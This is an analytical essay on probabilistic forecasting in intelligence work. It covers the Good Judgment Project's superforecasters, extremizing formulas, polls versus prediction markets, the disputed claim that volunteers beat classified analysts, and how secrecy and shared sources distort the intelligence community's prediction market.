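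In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers replies that knowing which questions to answer, and when, is part of being a good forecaster. She has proposed a joint experiment in which everyone answers the same questions within the same period. The original study had partly guarded against the problem by comparing scores within each question. The benefits of teams and training also remained after the researchers allowed for when people first forecast and how often they updated.

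Because forecasters were assigned at random, it is fairly safe to say that teams and training improved scores under the tournament's rules, but we can't tell how. If much of the gain came from volunteers' freedom to choose which questions to answer and when, an intelligence agency would gain less, because its managers assign questions and deadlines.

### Superforecasters

After the first year, the project put its superforecasters, the top 2 percent, in five teams of 12. The researchers had informally asked experts what would happen, and the experts disagreed. Sceptics expected the superforecasters to regress toward the mean, as people usually do when they rank highly through luck.

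The superforecasters stayed ahead as a group. They beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year, and *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* reports that they didn't regress toward the average in either of two consecutive years. Individuals moved in and out of the top group, but Kokotajlo writes that roughly 70 percent kept their status from one year to the next. Luck alone would have kept about 2 percent of them there.

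Their advantage was especially large early on. In the first week of a question they scored 0.25, about the same as ordinary volunteers working alone scored in the last week. Over all four years, according to a passage Kokotajlo quotes, superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than regular forecasters looking 100 days ahead. This is the tournament result most directly relevant to strategic warning, because it suggests that choosing the right people can give months more notice on some questions.

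It is hard to say why some forecasters were more accurate than others. In *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) studied 743 participants who made more than 150,000 forecasts. The best forecasters scored higher on tests of intelligence and political knowledge, and were more willing to look for evidence against their own views. They also worked harder. Superforecasters answered more questions than members of regular teams and made an average of 7.8 forecasts on each, compared with 1.6.

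In *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) call frequent updating the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy. Neglecting to update hurt forecasters' scores because the daily scoring carried old forecasts forward. Volunteers who declared an outcome certain were right only about 70 percent of the time in the first fifth of the period a question was open, compared with about 90 percent in the last fifth. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters sometimes overreacted to news, but that underreacting was the bigger problem.

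Still, the project didn't randomly assign anyone to update more often, so frequent updaters may simply be people who follow the news closely. The superforecasters' accuracy is also hard to attribute to one cause, because they received a flattering title and talented teammates at the same time. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledged that they didn't know how well the group would have done without the title. Teamwork probably doesn't explain everything, though. Atanasov and colleagues found that in the fourth season, a prediction market of superforecasters trading independently had a Brier score 20 percent lower than a market with many more ordinary traders.

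The plain average of forecasts from just two superforecaster teams, 24 to 28 people in total, was more accurate than the best formula for combining forecasts from 430 ordinary team members. To find those few people, however, the project had to score thousands of volunteers on hundreds of questions.

### Combining the forecasts

The project's winning formula combined its volunteers' forecasts, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records. In the fourth season it used only the most recent 20 percent of forecasts from ordinary teams, and it weighted the most accurate member's forecasts about 16 times as heavily as the median member's. It then pushed the combined probability towards 0 or 100 percent, a step called extremizing.

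The calculation uses odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 80 percent therefore means odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, called the log-odds, is zero at 50 percent, positive above it and negative below it. Leaving out the weights, the project averaged everyone's log-odds, multiplied the average by a factor a, and converted the result back to a probability:

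L = average of ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

combined probability = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−aL)).

Suppose five people put the chance of an event at 60, 70, 70, 75 and 80 percent. Their log-odds are 0.41, 0.85, 0.85, 1.10 and 1.39, which average 0.92. Converting that average back to a probability gives 71 percent. Multiplying it by a factor of 2 before converting raises the combined forecast to 86 percent, which is higher than any of the five individual forecasts.

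A combined forecast can justifiably be more confident than every member of the group if the members have different information. For example, an event might start with a 50 percent chance, and five people might each find a different, unrelated clue that alone would raise the chance to 70 percent. All five would say 70. For someone who saw all five clues, each clue would multiply the odds by 7/3, and together they would raise the odds to about 69 to 1, or nearly 99 percent. This corresponds to a factor of 5 in the formula. If all five people had read the same newspaper article, there would be only one clue and 70 percent would be right, which corresponds to a factor of 1.

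Real crowds fall in between, so the project estimated the factor from questions that had resolved. For the fourth season it used 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for superforecasters. In the example above, those factors would give 80 and 77 percent.

The lower figure for superforecasters makes sense because they had already shared much of what they knew. At a 2015 seminar, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asked whether they would do better working alone, with the formula pooling their forecasts. Tetlock replied that extremizing gave little benefit even across superforecaster teams that hardly communicated. The same reasoning applies to intelligence analysts who all read the same secret reports.

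The formula seems to have been the largest source of improvement at first. Tetlock and colleagues credited better statistics with a gain of about 35 percent over plain averaging, compared with roughly 10 percent each for recruitment, for training, and for teams or markets. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added up. By the fourth season, choosing better forecasters mattered more than the full formula, which improved on the plain average by only about 11 percent for ordinary teams (from 0.228 to 0.203) and 6 percent for superforecasters (from 0.166 to 0.156).

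Extremizing can also understate the risk of rare disasters, because it treats 50 percent as the neutral starting point. Suppose an attack has a base rate of 1 percent a year, and five analysts each find a different clue that would double the chance to 2 percent. Together, the clues justify a forecast of about 25 percent. The average of the five forecasts is 2 percent, and extremizing it by a factor of 2 would lower it to 0.04 percent, which is below the base rate even though every clue raised the risk. An agency could avoid this by measuring how far each forecast departs from the base rate instead of from 50 percent, but it would first have to know the base rate.

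### Polls against markets

The project also ran prediction markets alongside its polls. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (Atanasov et al., 2017) reports an experiment in which more than 2,400 people, randomly assigned to a market or a poll, forecast 261 events over two seasons. Market prices were more accurate than a plain average of the polls. However, team polls beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and good forecasters and then recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest early in questions that stayed open for a long time.

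Those markets relied on traders finding each other. In the third season, the project randomly assigned volunteers either to one of those markets or to one that used Hanson's automated market maker. The automated market was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.211 against 0.245 (lower is better), and it did particularly well where there were few traders. When Atanasov and colleagues compared the automated market with team polls in the fourth season, the polls had slightly lower scores, but the difference was not statistically significant.

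| Fourth season, 136 questions | Market | Team poll |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters | 0.215 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters | 0.173 | 0.156 |

Part of the remaining gap arose because market prices were too cautious. When the researchers extremized the superforecasters' market prices by the factor they used for polls, the score improved from 0.173 to 0.161. An organisation can also use markets and polls together. In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) found that combining market prices with traders' own stated probabilities gave more accurate forecasts than prices alone, so the traders evidently knew things that their trades did not fully reflect.

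Polls also make it easier to identify skilled forecasters, because a trader can finish near the top of a market through one large, lucky bet. Among ordinary forecasters who stayed in the same system for two consecutive seasons, the correlation between their rankings in each season was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets. The difference disappeared at the very top, and the best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters when both joined superforecaster teams.

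### Forecasting what would have happened

After ACE, IARPA paid for research that combined the crowd with software, in the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. It also paid for research on counterfactual forecasts, which are judgements about what would have happened if someone had acted differently. ACE could not score these. Officials make such judgements whenever they draw lessons from a failure, for example by concluding that an earlier warning would have prevented an attack. They also need them to fairly score a forecaster whose warning prevented the event.

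ACE included some conditional questions, such as how fast the eurozone would grow if a certain country defaulted on its debt. A conditional question resolves only if the condition comes true, and even then the answer doesn't isolate the effect of the condition. A country that defaults and its neighbours may be in trouble for other reasons.

IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* noted that there was little research on whether the usual ways of learning lessons produced the right ones. Since nobody can rerun history, FOCUS had hundreds of people make predictions about complex simulations, in which researchers can change one decision and see what follows. IARPA now states that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but it gives no accuracy figures and doesn't identify which techniques worked. FOCUS therefore provides a way to test counterfactual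 forecasts, but no measured gain to compare with those from ACE.

Researchers have since used this approach to test AI systems. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests forecasting with Freeciv, a strategy game about the rise of civilisations, because real outcomes arrive slowly, extreme events are rare and counterfactual questions are hard to score. Skill at predicting a game may not carry over to predicting governments, since the game's rules are fixed and its designers know them.

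### What the questions left out

ACE's questions covered a narrower range than warning does. Half lasted 82 days or less, and most of the rest closed within a year. According to Kokotajlo, IARPA chose them so that a reasonable answer would lie between 10 and 90 percent. That range was sensible for a contest, because questions with obvious answers don't separate good forecasters from bad ones, but it left out most of the low-probability disasters that warning analysts worry about.

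The questions were also mostly about familiar kinds of events, such as elections, resignations, market prices and border clashes. A forecaster can look up how often presidents lose office or how much oil prices usually move in three months. The most useful lesson in the training, finding a comparison class, depends on having past records like these. Kokotajlo argues that the skills probably apply beyond such familiar events, because ACE covered a wide range of subjects and people who did well on some questions tended to do well on others. He also notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so at five or ten.

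His argument is plausible for habits such as updating often and looking for contrary evidence, which don't depend on the subject. It is weaker for the size of the gains, because the project estimated its weights and extremizing factor from hundreds of resolved questions of the same general type as the new ones. No such record exists for an event that has never happened.

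## Did the crowds beat the intelligence analysts?

The Good Judgment Project is best known for the claim that its forecasters beat intelligence analysts, which its experiments didn't test. David Ignatius reported in his Washington Post column *More Chatter Than Needed* on 1 November 2013 that the tournament's top forecasters had done about 30 percent better than the average for intelligence analysts "who could read intercepts and other secret data". If so, a government that wants early warning might gain more from recruiting talented amateurs than from collecting more secrets.

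Ignatius was mainly writing about electronic surveillance. He attributed the finding to "a participant in the project" and did not give any scores, say how many questions there were or describe what the analysts had done. The forecasting researcher Christian Ruhl, commenting on the review *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022), said that somebody had leaked the finding to Ignatius and that the intelligence community never denied it.

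Other writers soon repeated Ignatius's claim, often in a stronger form. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) cited him and said that a $5 million-a-year tournament had reportedly out-forecast an intelligence community with a budget of more than $5 billion. A prize-winning essay from the U.S. Naval Institute quoted his sentence. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016) described the losers as "professional CIA analysts".

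### The study behind the number

The source people usually find is an unpublished paper by Seth Goldstein, a programme manager at IARPA, and three colleagues. It is part of a case study by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. Goldstein's team compared forecasts from the Good Judgment Project with prices on the ICPM, the play-money market for officials with security clearances. They used 139 questions from the tournament's third season, between August 2013 and May 2014.

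The project's best method had an average Brier score of 0.15, compared with 0.23 for the ICPM. The project's error was 34.7 percent lower, according to Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, two executives at Good Judgment, the company that grew out of the project. The scores appear to be on the tournament's usual 0-to-2 scale.

Ignatius can't have been reporting these results, at least not in their final form, because fewer than 20 percent of the 139 questions had closed when his column appeared, as Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler point out. They suggest he might have seen figures from the second season, but they don't know. The famous number therefore has no published source, and the study people cite for it came later and measured something else.

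The winning forecast came from "All Surveys Logit", a version of the project's pooling formula that drew on ordinary volunteers as well as superforecasters. It took account of people's past accuracy, expertise and results on psychological tests. Goldstein's team chose it afterwards because it had done best on these questions, which would normally make the winner look better than it is. But they pointed out that several of the project's other formulas came within 2 percent of it, so this is probably a minor problem.

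The officials' losing forecast was the market price on the ICPM. Some of the project's volunteers also traded on a market of their own, which reportedly did about as well as the ICPM. The plain average of the volunteers' stated probabilities did notably worse. So the volunteers had a clear lead over the officials only when a sophisticated formula combined the volunteers' forecasts, and nobody applied such a formula to the officials' forecasts.

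Kokotajlo quotes a statement that fits this account. According to it, the project beat the ICPM by 25 or 30 percent, and superforecasters beat the project's own public market by about the same margin. If both claims are right, the public market and the classified one performed about equally well.

### People or method?

The Arb review concludes that the gap was partly due to how the project combined forecasts. The fourth-season results from Atanasov and colleagues allow a rough check, because they separate the effect of polling from that of choosing better forecasters. Superforecasters in team polls had a Brier score 27 percent lower than ordinary forecasters in a market, which is close to the famous figure. Replacing markets with polls accounts for a fifth to a third of that difference, and replacing ordinary forecasters with superforecasters accounts for the rest. The exact split depends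 on which change one makes first.

These were different questions in a different year, so the split is only a guide. But it suggests that the project's main advantage was knowing who its best forecasters were and being able to give them more weight. An intelligence agency could do the same with its own staff. A pool of the best forecasters among cleared officials might have matched or beaten the volunteers, but no published result shows whether it would have.

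The scoring may also have helped the volunteers a little. Suppose a question asks whether a ceasefire will collapse within 100 days. If it collapses on day 5, the question closes and the first day's forecast makes up a fifth of the average score, compared with a hundredth if the ceasefire holds. A forecaster can therefore improve her expected score by overstating the chance of a collapse at the start. The project rewarded its poll forecasters on this daily average, and Goldstein used the same measure, but the ICPM rewarded its traders under a different rule.

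Traders on the ICPM chose their own questions, so the market was not a panel of specialists. Ruhl notes that an expert on the Horn of Africa may have been betting on the price of the rouble. Some traders may have stayed within their field, while others may have treated the market as a game or a break from work. The published data don't show which was more common.

Even people close to the research have described the result wrongly. A 2017 paper by Mellers and colleagues, quoted in the Arb review's discussion, cited Goldstein's study as evidence that superforecasters outperformed US intelligence analysts by about 30 percent. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler acknowledge that their company's website added to the confusion. They say no data exist on whether any individual superforecaster was more accurate than any individual analyst in 2013–14.

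They argue indirectly that superforecasters would probably have beaten the ICPM too. In the fourth season, a market of superforecasters was about as accurate as the "All Surveys Logit" formula, which had beaten the ICPM a year earlier. The data can't confirm the conclusion, because the argument combines two seasons with different questions and treats a difference that was not statistically significant as no difference.

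On a similar kind of platform, volunteers who read the news did about as well as officials who could also read secret reports. That result is still impressive, but it is a tie, and it comes from a market that few analysts would have regarded as their real work.

### Turning a report into a probability

Analysts' real work is writing reports, which are much harder to score. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, Lehner, Michelson and Adelman proposed asking several people to read a report and state the probability it implies for a particular event. The average is a fair summary of the report's forecast if the readers' numbers are close together, but if they are far apart, the report didn't really make a forecast. Lehner and colleagues tried this on ten open-source products, including the declassified key judgements of two National Intelligence Estimates, and found their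 forecasts reasonably well calibrated.

Stastny and Lehner used a version of the method in 2018 to compare classified reports with the ICPM. They took 41 high-quality reports from October 2012 to May 2014, which covered more than 30 regions. Each report expressed the consensus of experts from several agencies. The researchers drew 99 forecasts from the reports and turned each into a question for the market. They defined 71 of the questions precisely, for example by defining a "lethal confrontation" as at least 100 deaths within a week, and kept the reports' vaguer language for the other 28.

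Five experienced analysts who hadn't written the reports served as readers. Each reader first gave their own probability for the event, then read the report and stated the probability it implied. They then adjusted the implied probability for any news since publication, and finally updated their own. The readers had other jobs, so most questions had only two or three readers, and 16 had just one. The researchers compared the readers' numbers with the market price on the same day.

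The market was more accurate than the reports, with a mean absolute error of 0.302 against their 0.416. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the probability and the outcome, so a forecaster who gives a 70 percent chance to something that happens has an error of 0.3.

The market had fresher information than the reports, but this seems to explain at most a small part of its lead. The questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out, and its lead was smaller when the delay was long. When readers allowed for recent news, the reports' error fell only to 0.394.

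Both sides were badly calibrated and tended to overestimate the chance of an event. When the reports seemed to imply a chance of 60 to 80 percent, the event happened 8 times out of 24, and when the market gave a chance in that range, it happened 4 times out of 15. This bias could be reasonable for a body whose job includes warning, since missing an attack usually does more harm than preparing for one that never comes. The Brier score and the absolute error don't account for that difference. Tetlock and Mellers make this point about Brier scoring, remarking that an analyst who was wrong only once, but missed World War III, "should not expect public acclaim".

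The readers also disagreed about what the reports meant. On 22 of the 83 questions with at least two readers, their estimates were 50 percentage points or more apart. One reader might have taken a report to imply a 20 percent chance and another 70 percent. The readers were seasoned analysts and the reports were some of the government's best work, so a busy minister would probably do no better. Kent had found the same problem with the phrase "serious possibility" more than sixty years earlier.

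Yet the reports contained useful knowledge. In 37 cases a reader moved their forecast away from the report's apparent conclusion, and in 32 of those the new forecast was more accurate. One reader began at 60 percent, took the report to imply 75, and dropped to 25. Presumably the report's explanation of the causes was more informative than its prediction. These cases are only a small part of the data, but they suggest that a crowd's forecast could replace the one in a report, while the rest of the report would still be useful.

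### Were the readers scoring the reports or themselves?

The Canadian defence psychologist David Mandel doubted that people could give their own forecast and then ignore it when inferring one from a report. In *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate* (2019), he reanalysed the data and found a correlation of 0.52 between the readers' personal forecasts and the ones they inferred from the reports. Readers who were poor forecasters also made the reports look inaccurate. Across the five readers, the accuracy of their own forecasts and the accuracy of their inferred forecasts correlated at 0.98.

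Mandel also calculated Brier scores for all the forecasts, on the 0-to-1 scale.

| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| ICPM price | 0.188 |
| Reader's own forecast, before reading the report | 0.194 |
| Reader's view of what the report implied | 0.252 |
| The same, adjusted for later news | 0.238 |
| Reader's own forecast, after reading the report | 0.150 |

The second row weakens the case for the market most. Before reading the report, analysts working alone were about as accurate as a market with thousands of registered participants. After reading it, they did better than the market on average, but the difference was not statistically significant. If the market's strength was the wisdom of crowds, it should have clearly beaten analysts working alone.

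In the third row, the reports, as these readers understood them, did no better than a constant forecast of 50 percent. But with only five readers, the result depends heavily on who they were. The best reader had an average score of 0.145 and the worst 0.362.

Stastny and Lehner replied that the correlation of 0.52 proves much less than it seems to. If someone guesses next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto and then copies the forecasts from a weather website, the two sets of numbers will correlate strongly because summers are warm and winters are cold, even if the copying is perfectly faithful. A fairer test is whether a reader's inferred forecasts follow their own opinions more closely than they follow other readers' opinions. They did, with an average correlation of 0.43 for readers' own opinions and 0.26 for other readers' opinions. From these figures, Stastny and Lehner estimated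 that personal bias explained about 12 percent of the variation in the inferred forecasts.

They also argued that a report has no hidden "true" probability for readers to recover. The writers of a report may have meant nothing more exact than "fair chance", and the only accuracy that can matter to a policymaker is the accuracy of what they understand the report to say.

The reply is persuasive about the size of the bias. The second argument is good if the question is how well reports inform their readers, but not if the question is how well analysts foresee events. An analyst may have believed that the chance was 20 percent, written "cannot rule out", and been scored on a reader's guess of 50 percent. The reply also doesn't explain the second row of the table. Stastny and Lehner suggested that combining independent forecasts works better than negotiating a consensus, which is plausible, but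 Mandel lists several other differences that could have produced the same result. ICPM traders choose their questions and when to forecast, get clear feedback, and are volunteers who presumably like making numerical predictions. Analysts have to answer assigned questions by a deadline and are accountable to their managers for the result.

Later scholarship mostly repeats the main finding without mentioning the dispute over it. *Obstacles to Harnessing Analytic Innovations in Foreign Policy Analysis* (Samotin, Friedman and Horowitz, 2022) cites the 2018 study for the claim that ICPM forecasts were more accurate than traditional reports, and Tetlock's book *Superforecasting* for the claim that ACE's forecasts were more accurate than the ICPM's. The first claim is weaker than it sounds, but Goldstein's 139 questions support the second well.

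### Canadian analysts who wrote down numbers

Analysts in one intelligence unit recorded their own probabilities, which avoided the problem of interpretation. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, studied the Middle East and Africa division of Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which serves the Privy Council Office and other senior officials. From March 2005 to December 2011, the division's 15 analysts attached a number from 0 to 10 to most of their forecasts in internal drafts, but the numbers did not appear in the finished reports. Two outside experts judged whether each event had happened.

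The analysts' 1,514 forecasts were very accurate, with 94 percent on the right side of 50 percent. Their average Brier score on the 0-to-1 scale was 0.074, compared with 0.240 for someone who always gave the base rate. The improvement came from discrimination. In the sum from the first section, uncertainty of 0.240 plus a calibration error of 0.016 minus discrimination of 0.182 gives 0.074. Senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones, although experience had made no difference in Tetlock's earlier research.

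The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they forecast, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more underconfident on harder questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suspect the cause is a professional norm of caution, because analysts have to defend their judgements to sceptical managers and readers.

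Underconfidence is easy to correct on average. The researchers replaced each number with a more extreme one from the same scale, so that 7.5 became 9 and 9 became 10. This cut the typical calibration error from 12.7 to 4.6 percentage points. They cautioned that other agencies should study their own forecasts before copying the correction.

The correction also needs care when forecasts are used for warning, because it turns a 1 in 10 chance into zero. In one forecast, the unit judged it "very unlikely [1/10]" that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. The correction would put the chance of that war at zero. This improves the average score because most wars that analysts call very unlikely don't happen, but it removes the small probability that a defence minister most needs to know about.

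The good scores might also reflect easy questions. Tetlock and Mellers noted that more than half of the forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analysts were almost certain and right. About 96 percent of all the forecasts concerned events less than a year away. Experts rated the questions' difficulty after the events, when outcomes tend to look more predictable than they were. Mandel and Barnes excluded the roughly one-fifth of numbered forecasts whose outcomes were ambiguous, as well as forecasts too vague to receive a number. The score was still good when they added each group back with rough values, worsening to 0.090 with the first and 0.097 with the second.

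Tetlock and Mellers also reported that the Good Judgment Project's best teams had scores similar to the Canadians' over similar periods. In Goldstein's figures, the project's winning score was 0.15, which is 0.075 on the scale that Mandel and Barnes used and almost exactly the Canadian result. The two groups may still have differed in skill, because they answered different questions and the project's may well have been harder. But these data don't support the claim that crowds beat professional analysts in general.

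The Canadian forecasts also scored much better than the American reports, at 0.074 against 0.252. Some of that gap must come from the questions, which Stastny and Lehner thought were unusually difficult, and some may come from the analysts. But the Canadians scored the author's own number, while the Americans scored a number that somebody else inferred from the author's prose, and that inference probably lost a good deal of accuracy.

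### A trial that would settle it

Outside intelligence, the few direct comparisons between forecasters and specialists show small differences. The Arb review judged that forecasters and health professionals did about equally well in the best study it found, which was about health. It found only one study that compared a pooled crowd of forecasters with a pooled crowd of experts, in which the forecasters led by about 3 percent. Institute for Progress' *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters* concludes that experts are probably not as uniformly bad at prediction as readers of Tetlock's early work came to believe. That belief rests partly on a misreading, because the "dilettantes" who matched specialists in Tetlock's 2005 book were themselves experts forecasting outside their own field.

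Mandel has proposed a cleaner test for the agencies. Organisers would give the same questions to the ICPM and to analysts working alone or in small teams by their usual methods. Some analysts would answer with the seven verbal steps of Directive 203 and others with numbers. This would show whether the market was better than ordinary analysis and how much accuracy was lost by using words instead of numbers, and nobody would have to guess what a report meant.

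To test the claim about superforecasters, the organisers would have to add two groups of equal size, one of superforecasters and one of analysts who specialise in the subject. Everyone would answer the same questions on the same days, and each group's forecasts would be combined by the same formula. The organisers would also need to measure individual accuracy in both groups, since a superforecaster may beat the typical specialist even if the groups' combined forecasts are equally accurate. Giving half of the specialists only public information would separate the effect of expertise from that of access to classified information.

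The trial would have to be large. Goldstein found a gap of about 0.04 on the 0-to-1 scale between the volunteers and the ICPM. If scores varied from one forecast to the next as much as they did in Mandel's reanalysis, the organisers would need nearly 500 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap of that size. The difference between two pooled forecasts would probably vary less than the difference between a market and a single reader, so a few hundred questions might be enough. ACE asked that many over four years. Mandel thinks such comparisons are simple in principle but rare because the intelligence community seldom gives researchers the opportunity.

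## What do secrecy and classification do to a pooled forecast?

Access to secret reports doesn't seem to have made the ICPM more accurate than the Good Judgment Project's public market. The secrets may have added little on the questions asked, or they may have helped while the conditions of working in secret cancelled the gain. Secrecy shrinks the pool of forecasters, gives them the same sources and limits what they can tell each other. The published data don't separate these effects, but we can work out how each would distort a forecast and roughly how much it could matter.

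### How the ICPM worked

The market ran on the intelligence community's top secret network. It used points because real money could have created conflicts of interest for officials who report on events or influence them. Most questions stayed open for several months to a year.

Samotin and colleagues cite an estimate, from a January 2018 presentation, of 190,000 forecasts by 4,300 people over roughly the first seven or eight years. That is an average of 44 forecasts per person, or about 70 a day in total across all open questions. Only several hundred people took part frequently. By comparison, Inkling Markets, a public site where people traded with play money, had 50,000 registered users and took 750 to 1,000 forecasts a day, according to Washingtonian's *US Agencies Are Using the Web to Pick Our Brains* (2015).

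The ICPM let traders pick their own questions, which can work well because people tend to pick subjects they know. The Washingtonian reporter who tried Inkling made money on world politics, avoided science and technology, and lost whenever he bet on sport. But traders can also ignore important questions. If only six officials in the intelligence community understand a foreign weapons laboratory, a question about it may attract one of them, or none.

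Participation can be thin even without secrecy. SciCast, which was open to the public, had about 200 active users in a given month, and the top 15 accounted for a third of the activity. But a public market can advertise for more users, while a classified one can admit only people with clearances, who have to be in a secure room to use it. One official told Samotin and colleagues that a phone app would have helped, but an app would be hard to provide because people may not carry phones near the classified network. In the public tournament, forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate, but the ICPM's traders couldn't update from home when news broke in the evening.

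### What a trade costs

The price in Hanson's automated market maker moves with every fraction of a share, so the cost of a trade is the sum of many slightly different prices. The program keeps track of this with a single formula:

C = b × ln(e^(Y/b) + e^(N/b)).

Y and N are again the numbers of "yes" and "no" shares that traders have bought, and b, the liquidity parameter, sets how hard the price is to move. A trader pays the difference between C after the trade and C before it. If each share pays one point, the cost of raising the price from p to q simplifies to

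cost = b × ln((1 − p) ÷ (1 − q)).

Suppose b is 100, the market price implies a 10 percent chance of a coup, and an analyst who has read a good report believes the chance is 40 percent. To move the price to 40 percent, she spends 100 × ln(0.9 ÷ 0.6), or about 40.5 points, and gets about 179 shares. If the coup happens, she collects 179 points, for a profit of about 139. If it doesn't, she loses her 40.5 points. If her estimate is right, her expected profit is about 31 points.

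She has no reason to push the price further. If she moved it to 60 percent while still believing the probability was 40 percent, her expected profit would fall to 23 points, because she would be paying more for the last shares than she thinks they are worth. The profit on any trade equals b times the improvement in the logarithmic score of the market's forecast, so economists call this design a logarithmic market scoring rule. In effect, the sponsor pays people for improving the forecast. On a question that opens at 50 percent, the sponsor can never lose more than b × ln 2, or 69 points when b is 100.

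The value of b matters a great deal in a small market. The same 40.5 points would move the price from 10 percent to 88 percent if b were 20, but only to 13.6 percent if b were 1,000. If b is too low, one careless trader can badly distort the forecast until somebody else notices, and if it is too high, one well-informed trader may not have enough points to correct the forecast. A bad setting does less harm in a busy market because other people keep trading, but when only three officials are interested in a question, the setting may largely determine the forecast.

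Public accounts don't make clear whether the ICPM used this rule. Its price updated whenever a participant invested, which would fit an automated market maker. IARPA contacted Inkling, which sold software that included one, and MITRE invited Inkling's co-founder Adam Siegel to a meeting. But Siegel told Washingtonian, "I can't confirm that it's even happening." If the ICPM instead relied on traders to find each other, having so few of them would probably have hurt it more.

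### When everyone has read the same report

An automated market maker lets a small crowd trade, but it can't give the traders different information. People with the same clearance often read the same reports, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

Suppose three analysts start at 50 percent on whether a state will test a missile this month. All three read an intercepted phone call that multiplies the odds of a test by 4. Each has also noticed something different in the open press that multiplies the odds by 1.5, so each arrives at odds of 6 to 1, or 86 percent. Someone with all the evidence would count the intercept and each of the three press clues once, giving odds of 4 × 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 13.5 to 1, which is 93 percent. Treating the three forecasts as fully independent would instead give odds of 6 × 6 × 6, or 216 to 1, which is 99.5 percent. This counts the intercept three times and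 puts the chance of no test at about a fifteenth of the correct figure.

In the Good Judgment Project's formula, the correct extremizing factor here is about 1.45, rather than the naive 3. A factor estimated on public volunteers might not suit an agency whose forecasters work from the same files.

A standard result in statistics shows how little a bigger crowd helps. If n people make errors of the same typical size, and any two people's errors have a correlation of r, their average is only as reliable as the average of this many independent people:

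n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r).

With a correlation of 0.5, 300 regular traders are equivalent to just under 2 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, they are equivalent to nearly 10, and raising the number of traders to 3,000 hardly changes that. Nobody has published the correlation for ICPM traders, so these figures are only illustrations, but they suggest that an agency would gain more from admitting fifty people with different sources than five hundred more who read the same ones.

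A market has one advantage over a formula here. If the first trader to read the intercept moves the price from 50 to 80 percent, later readers can leave it there because it already reflects the intercept. But they have to guess why the price moved. A second trader who assumes that the first knew something else will multiply the odds by 4 again and buy until the price reaches 94 percent. Normally the second trader could ask the first, but classification rules may keep the first from saying what she read, or even that she read anything.

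In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories rested largely on one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made the story up. A prediction market among analysts who all trusted his reports would have given those claims a high probability, and the number of traders would have made them look well supported.

In the last section's comparison with classified reports, the ICPM's prices were too high. This is only weak support for the idea that traders double-counted evidence, because the reports' forecasts were also too high and the questions came from passages in which analysts were pointing out dangers.

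### The secrecy heuristic

People may also give a secret report more weight than it deserves. Travers, Van Boven and Judd (2014) tested this in three foreign policy experiments in *The Secrecy Heuristic*. In the first, participants gave secret information more weight than public information when recommending a policy. In the second, participants who were told that a piece of information was secret rated its quality more highly than those who were told the same information was public. In the third, participants viewed other people's national security decisions more favourably if the decisions were based on secret information.

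The second experiment is the cleanest because only the label differed. The first could in principle reflect an assumption that governments classify the more valuable material. That assumption is reasonable as a rough guide, since an intercepted order to attack is worth more than a newspaper's speculation about one. But officials classify a document because its disclosure would do harm, often by exposing a source, and a sensitive source can still be wrong.

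The participants were not intelligence analysts, who see secret documents every day and may be harder to impress. Analysts may also be more attached to secrets, having built careers on access to them. The data on classified reports allow only a loose check. After analysts read a report, their forecasts became more accurate in 113 cases and less accurate in 91, a difference that could be due to chance. So reading some of the government's best classified work helped modestly, at most, on those questions. This doesn't show that the analysts overrated the reports, but it gives officials reason to doubt that access to secrets makes a forecast much better.

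If analysts do share the bias, pooling their forecasts won't remove it. Suppose a report should double the odds of an event, but everyone who reads it quadruples them. If they all start at 50 percent, they will all say 80 percent when they should say 67, and their average will also be 80. An agency could test for this by having analysts record a probability before and after they read a classified report, and checking over several hundred questions whether their probabilities moved too far.

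The third experiment implies that, if decision-makers trust secret information more, a warning from a classified market may persuade a minister whom an equally accurate public forecast would not. That would help with the old problem of warnings that nobody believes, but it would make false alarms more persuasive to the same degree.

### Need to know, and prices without reasons

A top secret clearance doesn't give access to all top secret information. Agencies keep their most sensitive information in compartments that only people on an approved list can access. Some facts that would improve a market's forecasts therefore can't be shared in a market open to thousands of cleared people.

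An analyst may know from a compartmented source that a foreign leader is seriously ill. If she trades on a question about whether he will stay in office, everyone on the network sees the price move, and some may guess that an agency has a source close to him. If she doesn't trade, the forecast lacks the most important fact available. Sometimes even the question would reveal too much, because anyone who reads a question about whether a particular general will defect by June learns that somebody thinks he might.

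Compartments also prevent much of the open discussion that the Good Judgment Project's teams relied on. An official can enter a forecast of 40 percent without revealing a source, but colleagues can't test the forecast unless they know what evidence it is based on. A market is therefore likely to combine forecasts well but do a poor job of bringing together the arguments behind them.

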